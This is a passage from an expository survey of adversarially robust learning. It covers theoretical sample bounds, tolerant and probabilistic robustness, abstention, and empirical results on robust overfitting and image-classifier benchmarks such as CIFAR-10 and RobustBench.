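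Partial knowledge of U can be enough for robust learning. Suppose the learner knows the attacker can move an input by some distance, but not how far. The possible perturbation sets are then nested, and Lechner and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable in the realizable setting without queries. The learner finds the largest distance at which some classifier in the class has no robust errors on the training set, then trains as if that were the true distance. This works because the true distance cannot be larger, and a classifier that resists longer moves also resists shorter ones. Their proof adapts the 2019 compression argument, so the sample bound grows like d·2^d.

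In the agnostic setting this fails, even for some classes of VC dimension 1. Robust errors on the training set no longer show that the assumed distance is too large, because the best classifier may make errors even at the true distance. With a perfect attack oracle, the learner can solve the problem for nested sets using on the order of m² queries for m examples. If the learner does not know which of four norms measures the distance, there are four nested families. The oracle is still enough in the realizable setting, but without it the learner can fail with only two families.

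### Imperfect attacks and attackers who adapt

A perfect attack oracle must be able to certify that no allowed perturbation fools the classifier, which is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. The attack programs used in adversarial training only search for such a perturbation, and they can miss one that exists. For an attack program A, Montasser and colleagues replace robust error with the probability that A fools the classifier on a random example.

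Their method runs the online learner against A on a stream of fresh examples and outputs the first classifier to survive enough attacks in a row. If some member of the class has zero robust error, the online learner goes through at most L + 1 classifiers. A classifier that A fools more than 1 per cent of the time survives 701 attacks in a row with probability below 1 in 1,100. With L = 10, there are at most eleven classifiers, so the chance that any bad one survives is below 1 per cent, and the process takes at most 11 × 701 = 7,711 examples. In general, the number of examples is of order L log(L/δ)/ε.

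This guarantee holds even if A tailors each perturbation to the final classifier, because A did the same to every classifier in training. But it requires the program A to stay the same. If attackers study the final classifier and write a better program, their success rate can be far above 1 per cent. Many published defences have failed in this way.

The alternative is to keep learning after deployment. If the operator notices each successful attack and finds out the correct label, the online learner can treat it as one more mistake. Attacks then succeed at most L times, even if the attackers know the current classifier and change their methods whenever they like. For the 1,024 thresholds, the limit is ten over the system's lifetime. Thresholds on the real line have no such limit. The approach suits a spam filter on a company's own servers better than a system where one successful attack would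 be a disaster.

### Knowing the perturbations of the training examples

More often, the designer can describe U(x) for any given x, and the training algorithm uses the description only on the training examples. The 2022 paper *Adversarially Robust Learning* calls such algorithms local learners. A local learner has access to the hypothesis class, the training examples and their perturbation sets, but has no information about U elsewhere. Adversarial training, robust ERM, the 2019 boosting learner and both kinds of bagging are all local.

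The paper constructs a problem where every local learner fails and a learner that knows all of U needs no data. The inputs form columns. Each column has a top point, a middle point and a bottom point, and every classifier in the class labels the top point +1 and the bottom point −1. The middle points can have any pattern of labels, so the VC dimension is infinite. In each column, a coin toss decides whether the attacker can move only the top point or only the bottom point to the middle. To be robust, a classifier must label the middle point +1 if the attacker can move the top point there, and −1 if the attacker can move the bottom point there.

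Suppose the learner gets m examples, drawn uniformly from the top and bottom points of 3m columns. An example shows the result of the coin toss in its own column and no other, so the learner still knows nothing about at least 2m columns. A new example comes from one of these with probability at least 2/3. Whatever label the learner gives the middle point there, it is wrong with probability 1/2, and if it is wrong, the attacker can exploit it from only one of the two ends. The new example is at that end half the time. The expected robust error is therefore at least

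2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

This is an average over the coin tosses, so for at least one outcome the learner's expected robust error is 1/6 or more. The argument works for every m.

A learner that knows U can look up whether a middle point belongs to the perturbation set of the top point or the bottom point, and label it accordingly. Its robust error is zero before it has seen any examples. (The middle points never occur as unaltered inputs in the realizable setting, because the attacker can move them to either end and no classifier in the class is robust there.)

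This is consistent with the optimal rate for bagging, which applies only to classes with finite VC dimension. Restricted to 3m columns, the class has VC dimension 3m, so the bound for bagging is not useful until there are many more examples than columns.

### Using the perturbation set at prediction time

Randomised smoothing is a practical non-local method. To classify an input, it makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on them and outputs the most common label. The designer chooses the noise to suit U, for example Gaussian noise if the attacker can move an input a limited straight-line distance.

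Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee in 2019 for classifiers that output the label a network gives most often to noisy copies of the input x. Suppose there are two labels, the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and a fraction p of all possible noisy copies get the winning label. Then no change to x shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the output, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the attacker's change, and the vote ties when the change reaches this length.

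For a 32 by 32 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99 per cent give a guaranteed distance of 0.58. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 2 levels out of 255 moves the image by about 0.43, which is within that distance, but changing them all by 8 levels moves it by about 1.74, which is well outside. The method must also estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so each prediction takes many runs of the network.

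### The one-inclusion graph and why it fails under attack

Randomised smoothing does not make the best use of U. To find the best use, *Adversarially Robust Learning* generalises a 1994 method for ordinary learning by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth.

The learner receives m − 1 labelled examples and one unlabelled test input. It builds a graph with a vertex for every labelling of these m inputs that the class can produce, and joins two labellings with an edge if they differ on exactly one input. It gives each edge a direction. If the training labels allow either label for the test input, an edge joins the two possible labellings, and the learner predicts the test input's label in the labelling that the edge points to.

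Suppose we leave out each of the m inputs in turn. The learner makes a mistake on an input exactly when that input's edge points away from the correct labelling, so the number of mistakes equals the number of edges pointing out of that labelling. Haussler and his co-authors proved that one can always direct the edges so that no labelling has more than d outgoing edges, which gives an expected error of at most d/m. For thresholds on three points, the labellings −−−, −−+, −++ and +++ form a chain, and pointing every edge towards −−− leaves each labelling with at most one outgoing edge.

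An attacker breaks this argument in two ways. First, the attacker chooses the test input z from U(x), so z is no longer interchangeable with the training inputs and the leave-one-out count does not apply. Second, the graph depends on the test input, so two perturbations of the same x can produce different graphs with different directions. The learner may then label one perturbation correctly and the other wrongly, which counts as a robust error on x.

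### A graph of whole datasets

The global one-inclusion graph avoids both problems because it does not depend on the training set or the test input. Its vertices are all the datasets of m labelled examples that some member of the class fits with no robust errors. If two datasets have m − 1 examples in common and their remaining examples are (x, +1) and (x′, −1), they share one edge for each z that belongs to both U(x) and U(x′).

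An edge represents an ambiguity. Suppose the label +1 means "panda" and the learner has the m − 1 shared examples. It receives a picture z that could be an altered version of a panda x or of a gibbon x′. Both explanations fit all the information it has, so it must choose one, and the direction of the edge records the choice.

To label z, the learner lists every unaltered example that the attacker could have turned into z and that some member of the class could fit robustly together with the training set. If all of these examples have the same label, it outputs that label. Otherwise, it adds each example separately to the training set and checks whether any of the resulting datasets has all its edges for z pointing towards it. If one does, the learner outputs the label of the example added to form that dataset. Two datasets whose added examples have opposite labels cannot both pass, because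 they share an edge, which points only one way. If no dataset passes, the learner outputs +1.

For each dataset, we count the examples with at least one outgoing edge. An example with several outgoing edges counts once, since a single bad perturbation is enough to cause a robust error. If the largest count for any dataset is r, the learner trained on m − 1 examples has an expected robust error of at most r/m. In the problem with the columns, no middle point belongs to the perturbation sets of both ends, so the graph has no edges and r is 0.

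The best learner of this kind directs the edges to make r as small as possible. The paper proves that this learner's worst-case expected robust error with 2m − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with m examples, for the same class and U. The proof uses the other learner to direct the edges. For each dataset of 2m examples, that learner is trained on m random draws from the dataset. An example's edges point towards the dataset if, among the cases where the example was not drawn, the learner makes a robust error on it less than half the time. An edge cannot point towards both of its datasets, because the learner would have to give z both labels more than half the time. A learner with low robust error therefore gives directions with few outgoing edges, and the best directions have no more than these.

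The theorem does not cover computation. The graph contains every robustly fittable dataset of a given size, so it is infinite for most problems, and a program cannot direct its edges well in practice.

### When a particular attacker makes learning easy

The graph also determines which problems are robustly learnable. Let g be the largest m for which the graph on m-example datasets has a finite part where, however we direct the edges, some dataset has outgoing edges at a third or more of its examples. A class is robustly learnable for a given U exactly when g is finite. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is at least of order g/ε and at most of order (g/ε) log²(g/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

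The optimal rate for bagging is the best guarantee that depends only on d. But g also depends on U, and for a particular U, g can be much smaller than d.

When inputs have infinitely many numerical features, the class of halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin has infinite VC dimension. Yet if the attacker can change all but n of the features, by any amount, order n examples are enough for any fixed error and confidence. A halfspace that gives any weight to a feature the attacker controls has a robust error of 100 per cent, because the attacker can set that feature to an extreme value and get whatever label he wants. The learner can therefore ignore those features and learn an ordinary halfspace on the n safe ones. With 20 safe features, the classical formula for ERM gives about 57,000 examples for an error of 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

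A local learner can do this too, because the perturbation set of a single training example shows which features are safe. The attacker's power makes the problem easier by eliminating most of the class, but this is useful only if a halfspace on the safe features is accurate.

### Three conjectures from 2022

*Adversarially Robust Learning* ended with three conjectures about g, one of which was that g is at most a constant multiple of d. Montasser proved this in 2026, and it also follows from the leave-one-out bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri. For each edge of the graph, we train binomial bagging on the examples that the edge's two datasets share, and point the edge towards the dataset that agrees with the vote's label for z. An outgoing edge at an example then means that the vote makes a robust error when we leave that example out, which happens for at most 60d examples in any dataset. A third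 of g is therefore at most 60d, so g is at most 180d.

Another conjecture replaces g with the full-degree dimension, a simpler quantity that does not involve directions. It is the largest m for which some finite collection of m-example datasets has the property that each dataset has an edge to another member of the collection at every one of its examples. Without an attacker, this equals the VC dimension. The conjecture says that the full-degree dimension determines the number of examples needed for every class and every U. Hanneke and Shaeiri list it as open.

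The remaining conjecture concerns the robust shattering dimension, an older measure that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proposed in 2019. It is the largest number k of points z₁, …, z_k that meet two conditions. First, each z_i must be a permitted perturbation of two inputs, one intended to be positive and the other negative. Second, for every way of choosing one input from each pair, some member of the class must give the chosen inputs, and all their perturbations, the intended labels. Robust learning is possible only if this dimension is finite. The conjecture is that finiteness is not enough, because g can be arbitrarily large while the robust shattering dimension stays bounded. One reason to believe this is that the Natarajan dimension, a similar measure for problems with many labels, had just turned out not to determine what is learnable.

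Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) described this question as unresolved in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*. They proved the corresponding statement for learners that a computer program can implement, showing that a finite computable version of the dimension is necessary but not sufficient. The 2026 bounds do not settle the original question because they are upper bounds on g, and proving the conjecture requires examples where g is large.

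## Weaker guarantees that are easier to reach

A designer who lacks the compute to run robust ERM d* times, or who knows only roughly what an attacker can do, may settle for a weaker guarantee. One option is tolerance, where the classifier has to withstand a slightly weaker attacker than the one used to set the benchmark. The designer can also ignore a small fraction of the perturbations, or let the classifier decline to answer.

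A small example adapted from *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2022) helps to compare these options. Half the data lie at −1 with label −1, and half at 1 with label +1. The class again consists of thresholds, which label inputs +1 from t upwards and −1 below t. The attacker can move an input by any distance less than 1. Only t = 0 is robust. With t = 0.05, the attacker can move the inputs at 1 to 0.03, where the classifier labels them −1, so the robust error is 50 per cent.

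### Tolerance

In tolerant learning, the attacker can move an input by up to r, but the learner's robust error only has to be within ε of the lowest robust error that any member of the class achieves against moves of up to (1 + α)r. Ashtiani and colleagues argue that this weaker requirement suits practice, because designers usually pick the radius somewhat arbitrarily. For example, someone who protects images against changes of 8 levels per pixel could rarely justify choosing 8 over 7.

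In the example, let r = 0.8 and α = 0.25. The threshold t = 0 is perfect at the larger radius of 1, so the learner must be nearly perfect at 0.8, which any threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 achieves. The guarantee can also be empty. With r = 1 and the same α, the benchmark radius is 1.25, where every threshold has a robust error of at least 50 per cent, so a learner that fails on half the data meets the guarantee.

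The simplest learner in the 2022 paper does not need robust ERM at all:

1. Move each training input to a random point within distance (1 + α)r.
2. Run an ordinary learner once on the moved inputs.
3. To classify an input z, output the label that the resulting classifier ĥ gives to most of the ball of radius αr around z.

With 100 examples and r = 0.8, step 2 finds a threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 at least 98 per cent of the time. Nothing in the data would lead it to exactly 0, so the method fails without tolerance.

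To see what the method costs in n dimensions, suppose ĥ mislabels more than a third of the small ball around some z within distance r of x. This small ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + α)r around x and fills a fraction (α/(1 + α))^n of it. So ĥ mislabels more than a third of that fraction of the large ball. By Markov's inequality, this happens on at most a fraction ε of examples if the ordinary error of ĥ on the moved inputs is at most

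(ε/3)(α/(1 + α))^n.

On all other examples, at least two-thirds of every relevant small ball has the correct label, so a vote over 83 random points in the ball is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

With three features and α = 1/2, the ordinary learner must reach an error of ε/81, which may be achievable. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers and α = 0.1, it must reach an error below ε/10^3199. The method also requires some member of the class to have zero robust error at the larger radius.

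A second learner in the same paper avoids the exponential growth by boosting. Each round of boosting multiplies the error by a constant factor, so the number of rounds needed to reach such a tiny error grows only linearly with n. Smoothing then removes the remaining errors. This learner needs about d·n·log(1 + 1/α)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and a version with 1/ε² works in the agnostic setting. Its sample bound does not involve d*, which was a large improvement on the 2019 boosting learner.

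### Learners that stay in the class, or close to it

Both of these learners are improper. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* gives a proper learner that runs robust ERM only once, after enlarging every perturbation set by a random distance s no greater than the tolerance.

Choosing the radius s at random protects against a sudden jump in the benchmark, which is the lowest robust error on the training set. This error never falls as s grows, and it rises by at most 1 in total, so it can rise by more than ε/3 over a tiny step at only a few values of s. A random s probably avoids those values, and the learner then does nearly as well as it would at a slightly smaller radius.

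The proof also requires the class to be regular, meaning that every input lies in some ball of a fixed size where the classifier gives a single label. A regular classifier cannot err at an isolated point, so a fine enough grid will reveal any error. The number of grid points per perturbation set is exponential in n, but the sample bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it is about d·n/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

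This result covers perturbation sets of any shape. With such sets, proper learning without tolerance can fail even on halfspaces. The paper takes all halfspaces whose boundaries pass within a fixed distance of the origin, and a sphere around the origin with a slightly larger radius. Each halfspace labels some part of this sphere +1. The perturbation sets are pieces of the sphere, arranged so that every halfspace makes robust errors on at least m of 3m inputs labelled −1. The argument for the class of VC dimension 1 then applies. These halfspaces are regular, so a proper learner succeeds once it has some tolerance.

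Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, removed the regularity condition with a learner that they call "almost proper". If some member of the class has zero robust error at the larger radius, it takes two steps:

1. Run robust ERM on the training set at radius (1 + α)r to get a classifier ĥ.
2. To classify z, output the label that ĥ gives to most of the ball of radius αr around z.

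If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within distance r of x, then ĥ mislabels at least half of the small ball around z, and therefore at least a fraction η = ½(α/(1 + α))^n of the large ball around x. By standard VC theory, the large ball contains a set of roughly d/η points that includes at least one mislabelled point for every classifier in the class that mislabels at least a fraction η of the ball. If we mark such a set in every large ball, then ĥ mislabels a marked point whenever the smoothed classifier makes a robust error on x.

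It is therefore enough for ĥ to be right on the marked points, which form finite perturbation sets of size k, where k is roughly d/η. The counting bound for finite sets gives a sample size of order d log k/ε, and log k is about log d + n log(1 + 1/α). Up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε, the learner needs

(d(log d + n log(1 + 1/α)) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. The marked points appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to find them.

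For the agnostic setting, the paper uses a fixed grid instead. The learner runs robust ERM on the grid points within distance (1 + α)r of each training input to get a predictor ĥ, then gives a new input the label that ĥ assigns to the nearest grid point. This takes about d·n(log(1 + 1/α) + log n)/ε² examples.

Smoothing changes the output of ĥ only within distance αr of its decision boundary, but the smoothed classifier may still fall outside the class. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no fully proper learner works in general, even at VC dimension 1 and with a large tolerance. In the original construction, each classifier that fails on an input x has one private point in U(x), which a smaller radius might exclude. The new construction gives each such classifier infinitely many private points, x + r/p, x + r/p², x + r/p³, …, where p is a prime number that no other classifier uses. These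 points converge to x, so the classifier fails on x at every radius and tolerance doesn't help a proper learner. But the points have zero volume, so smoothing any classifier in the class removes all its errors.

### What tolerance still offers after bagging

Montasser points out that bagging improves on the 2025 sample bound without any tolerance. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

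| Learner | Training runs | Examples | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves, then smoothing (2022) | 1 ordinary run | (1 + 1/α)^n · d/ε | Smoothed member of the class |
| Boosting, then smoothing (2022) | Order n rounds of boosting | d·n/ε | Smoothed vote |
| Robust ERM at a random radius, regular classes only | 1 robust ERM | d·n/ε² | Member of the class |
| Robust ERM, then smoothing (2025) | 1 robust ERM | d·n/ε | Smoothed member of the class |
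| Bagging (2026), no tolerance | Order d* robust ERMs | d/ε | Vote |

For small colour images with α = 0.1, n log₂(1 + 1/α) is about 10,600, so the 2025 bound is larger than the bagging bound by roughly that factor. But the tolerant learner runs robust ERM only once, while bagging may need on the order of 2,047 runs for d = 10. A designer with plenty of data and little computing power may therefore still prefer tolerance, particularly when n is small. The saving is in training, because prediction is slow with both methods. Tolerance requires running ĥ on many nearby points, much as in randomised smoothing, and bagging requires a vote over thousands of networks.

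Ashtiani and colleagues also describe tolerant learning as learning against a "smoothed" attacker, who has imperfect control. The attacker chooses a point, and random noise then smooths the attack by moving that point within distance αr, as a camera might.

### Ignoring a small fraction of the perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) introduced the more forgiving loss that Raman and colleagues later studied. This loss ignores errors on up to a fraction ρ of U(x), measured under a fixed distribution such as the uniform one. Setting ρ to zero restores the full requirement, except that errors with zero probability are still ignored.

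This can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, Robey and colleagues give a class that needs on the order of log(1/ρ₀) examples under the full requirement, but only a constant number when ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀. The trap with 30 inputs shows how such a gap can arise. If each private point is expanded into a small region that fills at most one ten-millionth of its perturbation set, each classifier still has at most one region in any perturbation set. With ρ = 10⁻⁷, no classifier ever makes an error, so a learner needs no examples. Under the full requirement, ten examples are still too few for a proper learner.

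The gap applies only to proper learners. If a constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, the VC dimension is bounded, so bagging also needs only a constant number to meet the full requirement. The result also holds only for specially built classes. Raman and colleagues' version of the trap still makes every proper learner fail at any ρ below 1.

The difficulty comes from the jump at ρ, where a tiny change in the mislabelled fraction p changes the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues show that proper learning works for every class of finite VC dimension if the loss rises gradually, for example as min(p/ρ, 1). Such a loss depends on an average over perturbations, not on the worst one. For any fixed way of altering the inputs, the possible errors have VC dimension at most d, and averaging over many alterations does not make the errors harder to estimate.

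The loss can keep its sudden jump if the benchmark is stricter. Suppose the learner must be right on all but a fraction ρ of perturbations, but competes with the best classifier at a smaller fraction ρ*. Minimising the training error at level ρ* then succeeds with about d/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a loss that rises gradually from 0 at ρ* to 1 at ρ. This loss lies between the losses that jump at ρ* and ρ, so its uniform convergence is enough, and the learner never has to compute it.

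Ordinary robust ERM also gives a probabilistic guarantee. With about d/(ρ²ε²) examples, its error at level ρ is within ε of the best full robust error in the class. This holds for any fixed distribution over the perturbations, even one the learner does not know. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is ten million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agnostic bound for voting is only 1,000 examples on the same terms, and it covers every perturbation. The advantage of the probabilistic guarantee here is that it needs only one run of robust ERM.

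### Why an attacker can find the remaining fraction

In high dimensions, a region containing only a fraction ρ of the volume can come very close to the original input. This happens in the threshold example if the inputs have 3,071 extra coordinates, all zero in the data and ignored by the classifiers, and the attacker can move an input by a total distance of less than 1. A random perturbation spreads its movement over all 3,072 coordinates, so 99 per cent of perturbations lower the first coordinate by less than 0.042. With ρ = 0.01, even the threshold t = 0.95 therefore counts as error-free, although an attacker can change the label of the input at 1 by moving it only 0.06 straight towards the boundary. To rule out every threshold above 0.2, as tolerance does with r = 0.8, ρ would have to be below 10⁻⁶⁸⁰.

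The same geometry explains a result that Robey and colleagues prove for two Gaussian clouds. For any fixed ρ above zero, the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks like 1/√n, while the accuracy lost by requiring full robustness does not vanish. A probabilistically robust classifier loses little accuracy because it has to withstand only a very small movement towards its boundary.

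Their training method draws random perturbations and minimises the average loss on roughly the worst fraction ρ of them, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training method | No attack | Right on at least 99% of random perturbations | Attacker who searches |
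|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

The probabilistic method did best against random changes and kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy, but it offered no protection against an attacker who searches for a perturbation that works. Even an attacker who guesses at random can succeed if the system allows repeated attempts. If 1 per cent of the perturbations of an input succeed, 100 guesses have a 63 per cent chance of finding one. The guarantee suits sensor noise, or what Raman and colleagues call a "lazy adversary", who draws one perturbation at random and stops.

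### Declining to answer

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) drop the perturbation set in *Beyond Perturbations*. The training inputs come from a distribution P, while the test inputs can be anything. The learner receives the unlabelled test inputs before classifying them, and it may abstain on some. Some member of the class labels every input correctly, including those the attacker chose, so the guarantee uses own-label error.

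The learner needs both abstention and the unlabelled inputs. Let P be uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, and let the class consist of intervals, including the empty one. The learner sees 10,000 examples, all labelled −1. The target might be the empty interval or contain only one number, z, that the learner has not seen. If every test input is z, either answer is wrong for one of these targets, so the learner has to abstain.

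Without the test inputs, the learner could not identify z, so it would have to abstain on every number not in the training data, which is at least 99 per cent of them. With them, it can do better. If all the test inputs are z, it can abstain on z alone, and its abstention rate on P is one in a million. If the test inputs come from P, it can safely answer −1 everywhere, because with probability above 99 per cent, every interval that misses all 10,000 training examples contains less than 0.15 per cent of the numbers.

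For every class of finite VC dimension, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee a low rate of wrong answers on the test inputs and a low abstention rate on P. Under this guarantee, the learner may abstain on all of the attacker's inputs. Their algorithm is efficient if ordinary ERM for the class is efficient, and it does not search for the worst perturbation. The attacker can have unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner, but must choose the test inputs before the learner processes them. They also extend the guarantee to new inputs from the same test distribution. If attackers later change their methods, the learner needs a new batch of unlabelled inputs.

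### Four attackers on the same example

The table uses the earlier example with two data points and 3,072 coordinates. It shows what each attacker can do against the worst threshold that meets the tolerant guarantee (t = 0.2, for r = 0.8 and α = 0.25), the worst threshold that meets the probabilistic guarantee at ρ = 0.01 (t = 0.95), and a learner that can abstain.

| Attacker | Tolerance | Probabilistic robustness | Abstention |
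|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one random move of length below 1 | Practically no errors | Errors on less than 1% | Few errors, some abstention |
| Searches for the best move up to 0.8 | No errors | Errors on 50% | Few errors, up to 100% abstention |
| Searches for the best move below 1 | Errors on 50% | Errors on 50% | Few errors, up to 100% abstention |
| Replaces the input with anything | Errors on 100% | Errors on 100% | Few own-label errors |

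The learner in the last column has seen labels only at −1 and 1, which fit any threshold between them. If the attacker moves every input to 0.3 or −0.3, the learner can abstain on all of them and still answer on all clean data. If the attacker replaces the input at 1 with −5, the learner answers −1. This is not an error under the guarantee, because −1 is the correct label for −5, but an attacker who wanted the label −1 has succeeded.

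A classifier that can abstain is most useful where someone can deal with the inputs it rejects. A spam filter can send doubtful messages to a quarantine folder, although a spammer could then fill the folder. A car that has to react to a road sign within a second may have no safe way to abstain.

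## What adversarial training does in neural networks

Hanneke and Shaeiri describe robust ERM as a formalisation of adversarial training. Because adversarial training only approximates robust ERM, their theorems do not apply directly to neural networks. But experiments show that a network can keep getting better at resisting attacks on its training examples while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones, which is a failure the theory allows.

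### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 200 passes over the data. In both training and testing, they used a ten-step search for perturbations that changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. After 100 passes, they made the parameter updates ten times smaller. The robust test error soon fell to 43.2 per cent, then climbed to 51.4 per cent by the end, while the robust training error kept falling. Meanwhile, the error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9 to 13.4 per cent, so ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem.

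Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. By the end of training, the robust test error had risen from a low of 39.0 per cent to 45.6 per cent on SVHN, and from 71.9 to 78.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories). On the larger photographs of ImageNet, where the attacker could change each value by up to 4 levels, it rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent.

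The final CIFAR-10 network makes fewer robust errors on the training set than the earlier one, so it is better by the rule of robust ERM, but it does 8 percentage points worse on new images. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are evidently too few for uniform convergence over networks of this kind.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured the robust error on them throughout training and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9 per cent, close to the lowest reached during the run (46.7 per cent). Penalising large weights, covering patches of the training images and blending pairs of images all gave higher errors when training ran to the end, between 48.8 and 55.2 per cent.

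Much of the field's apparent progress at the time came from stopping training early. TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on clean images against the stability of the network's output, had a published robust error of 43.4 per cent. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, the error was 50.6 per cent. Plain adversarial training, stopped early, matched the published figure.

### What a measured robust error means

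These percentages count only the errors that an attack found. Each of those errors is real, but the attack may have missed others. Apart from sampling error, the measured robust error is therefore a lower bound on the true robust error, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The choice of attack can greatly change a model's measured robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the same training method scored 51.31 per cent against a 50-step search and 42.43 per cent against AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. Two follow the gradient of a loss, one looks for the nearest point with a different label, and one tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. The last helps expose gradient masking, where damaging perturbations exist nearby but the gradients don't help an attacker find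 them.

Adding more general-purpose attacks to AutoAttack barely changes the measured accuracy of the leading defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined 17 attacks and lowered the accuracy of top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences by less than one percentage point. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) shows that the number of queries an attack may make also affects the result.

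But a fixed suite isn't tailored to how a particular defence works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. The checklist calls for attacks adapted to the defence, several different kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has converged, meaning that running it longer would find few more errors.

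Adapted attacks are particularly important for defences that combine several predictions. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) presented a defence that aggregates information from several image scales, and tested it with AutoAttack, including a setting meant for defences that use randomness. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) cites a rebuttal titled *Gradient masking all-at-once: Ensemble everything everywhere is not robust*.

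The number of test images also affects how precisely robust accuracy can be measured. *Ensemble everything everywhere* used 128 images for quick checks and 1,024 for detailed ones. At a robust accuracy near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 9 percentage points with 128 images and 3 points with 1,024. With the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images it is about 1 point, which is still larger than many reported improvements.

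### Benchmark results and where the gains came from

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust networks, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The table shows the percentage of test images that the most robust network in each category labels correctly, next to the percentage for the best ordinary network without an attack.

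| Images and permitted change | Most robust network, no attack | Same network, AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per value | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per value | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

Differences in architecture explain part of the gap in ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet.

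In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) investigated what improves adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images from generative models, varied the quality of the images, and fitted formulas that predict the loss. More images, better images and larger networks all helped. With good images, the best use of extra computation was to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

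By this standard, an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters was too large for its training set. It scored 70.69 per cent under AutoAttack, while a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59 per cent with the same training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more computation to train a network on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one, and raised the record from 71.07 to 73.71 per cent. The current leader has the same architecture but adds a step after training, called MeanSparse, which removes small deviations of internal features from their averages.

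All these runs by Bartoldson and colleagues also used weight averaging, which kept a running average of the parameters over roughly the last 200 updates. The results therefore do not show how much it contributed. Weight averaging is somewhat like a vote, but it produces a single network of the original architecture, so it is still a proper method.

Scaling up much further looks impractical. The fitted formulas predict that accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, and that getting close to that would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

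The limit may partly come from the benchmark. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, the three members' average accuracy across all the images would be 90.46 per cent. The team judged that 727 of the images that fooled the network no longer clearly showed an object of the original category, and some clearly showed another. The usual definition of robust error counts these as the network's mistakes, although the attacker has arguably changed the correct label. Excluding these 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but even the higher score leaves about a fifth of the valid images misclassified.

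### Too few examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for a particular distribution, robustness can need more examples than accuracy does, and the gains from extra images suggest that this is also true of photographs. In the experiments by Rice and colleagues, the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping was self-training with the 500,000 extra images that Carmon and colleagues had used. Combined with early stopping, this self-training reduced the smaller network's robust error from 46.7 to 40.2 per cent.

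Gains from generated images are harder to interpret. A generator trained only on the original 50,000 photographs can add no information beyond what those photographs contain and what its designers built into it. If its images improve robustness, the original data must have contained useful information that adversarial training failed to extract. The gain is then as much evidence of a weakness in the training method as of a shortage of data.

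The optimal distribution-free bound is too loose to settle the question for large networks. If the VC dimension d of a network class with 79 million parameters is close to its parameter count, the leave-one-out bound of 60d/m for the vote stays above 100 per cent until the training set has about 4.7 billion images. Bounds of this type for ordinary training are just as uninformative, yet ordinary training generalises well.

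### Too small a network

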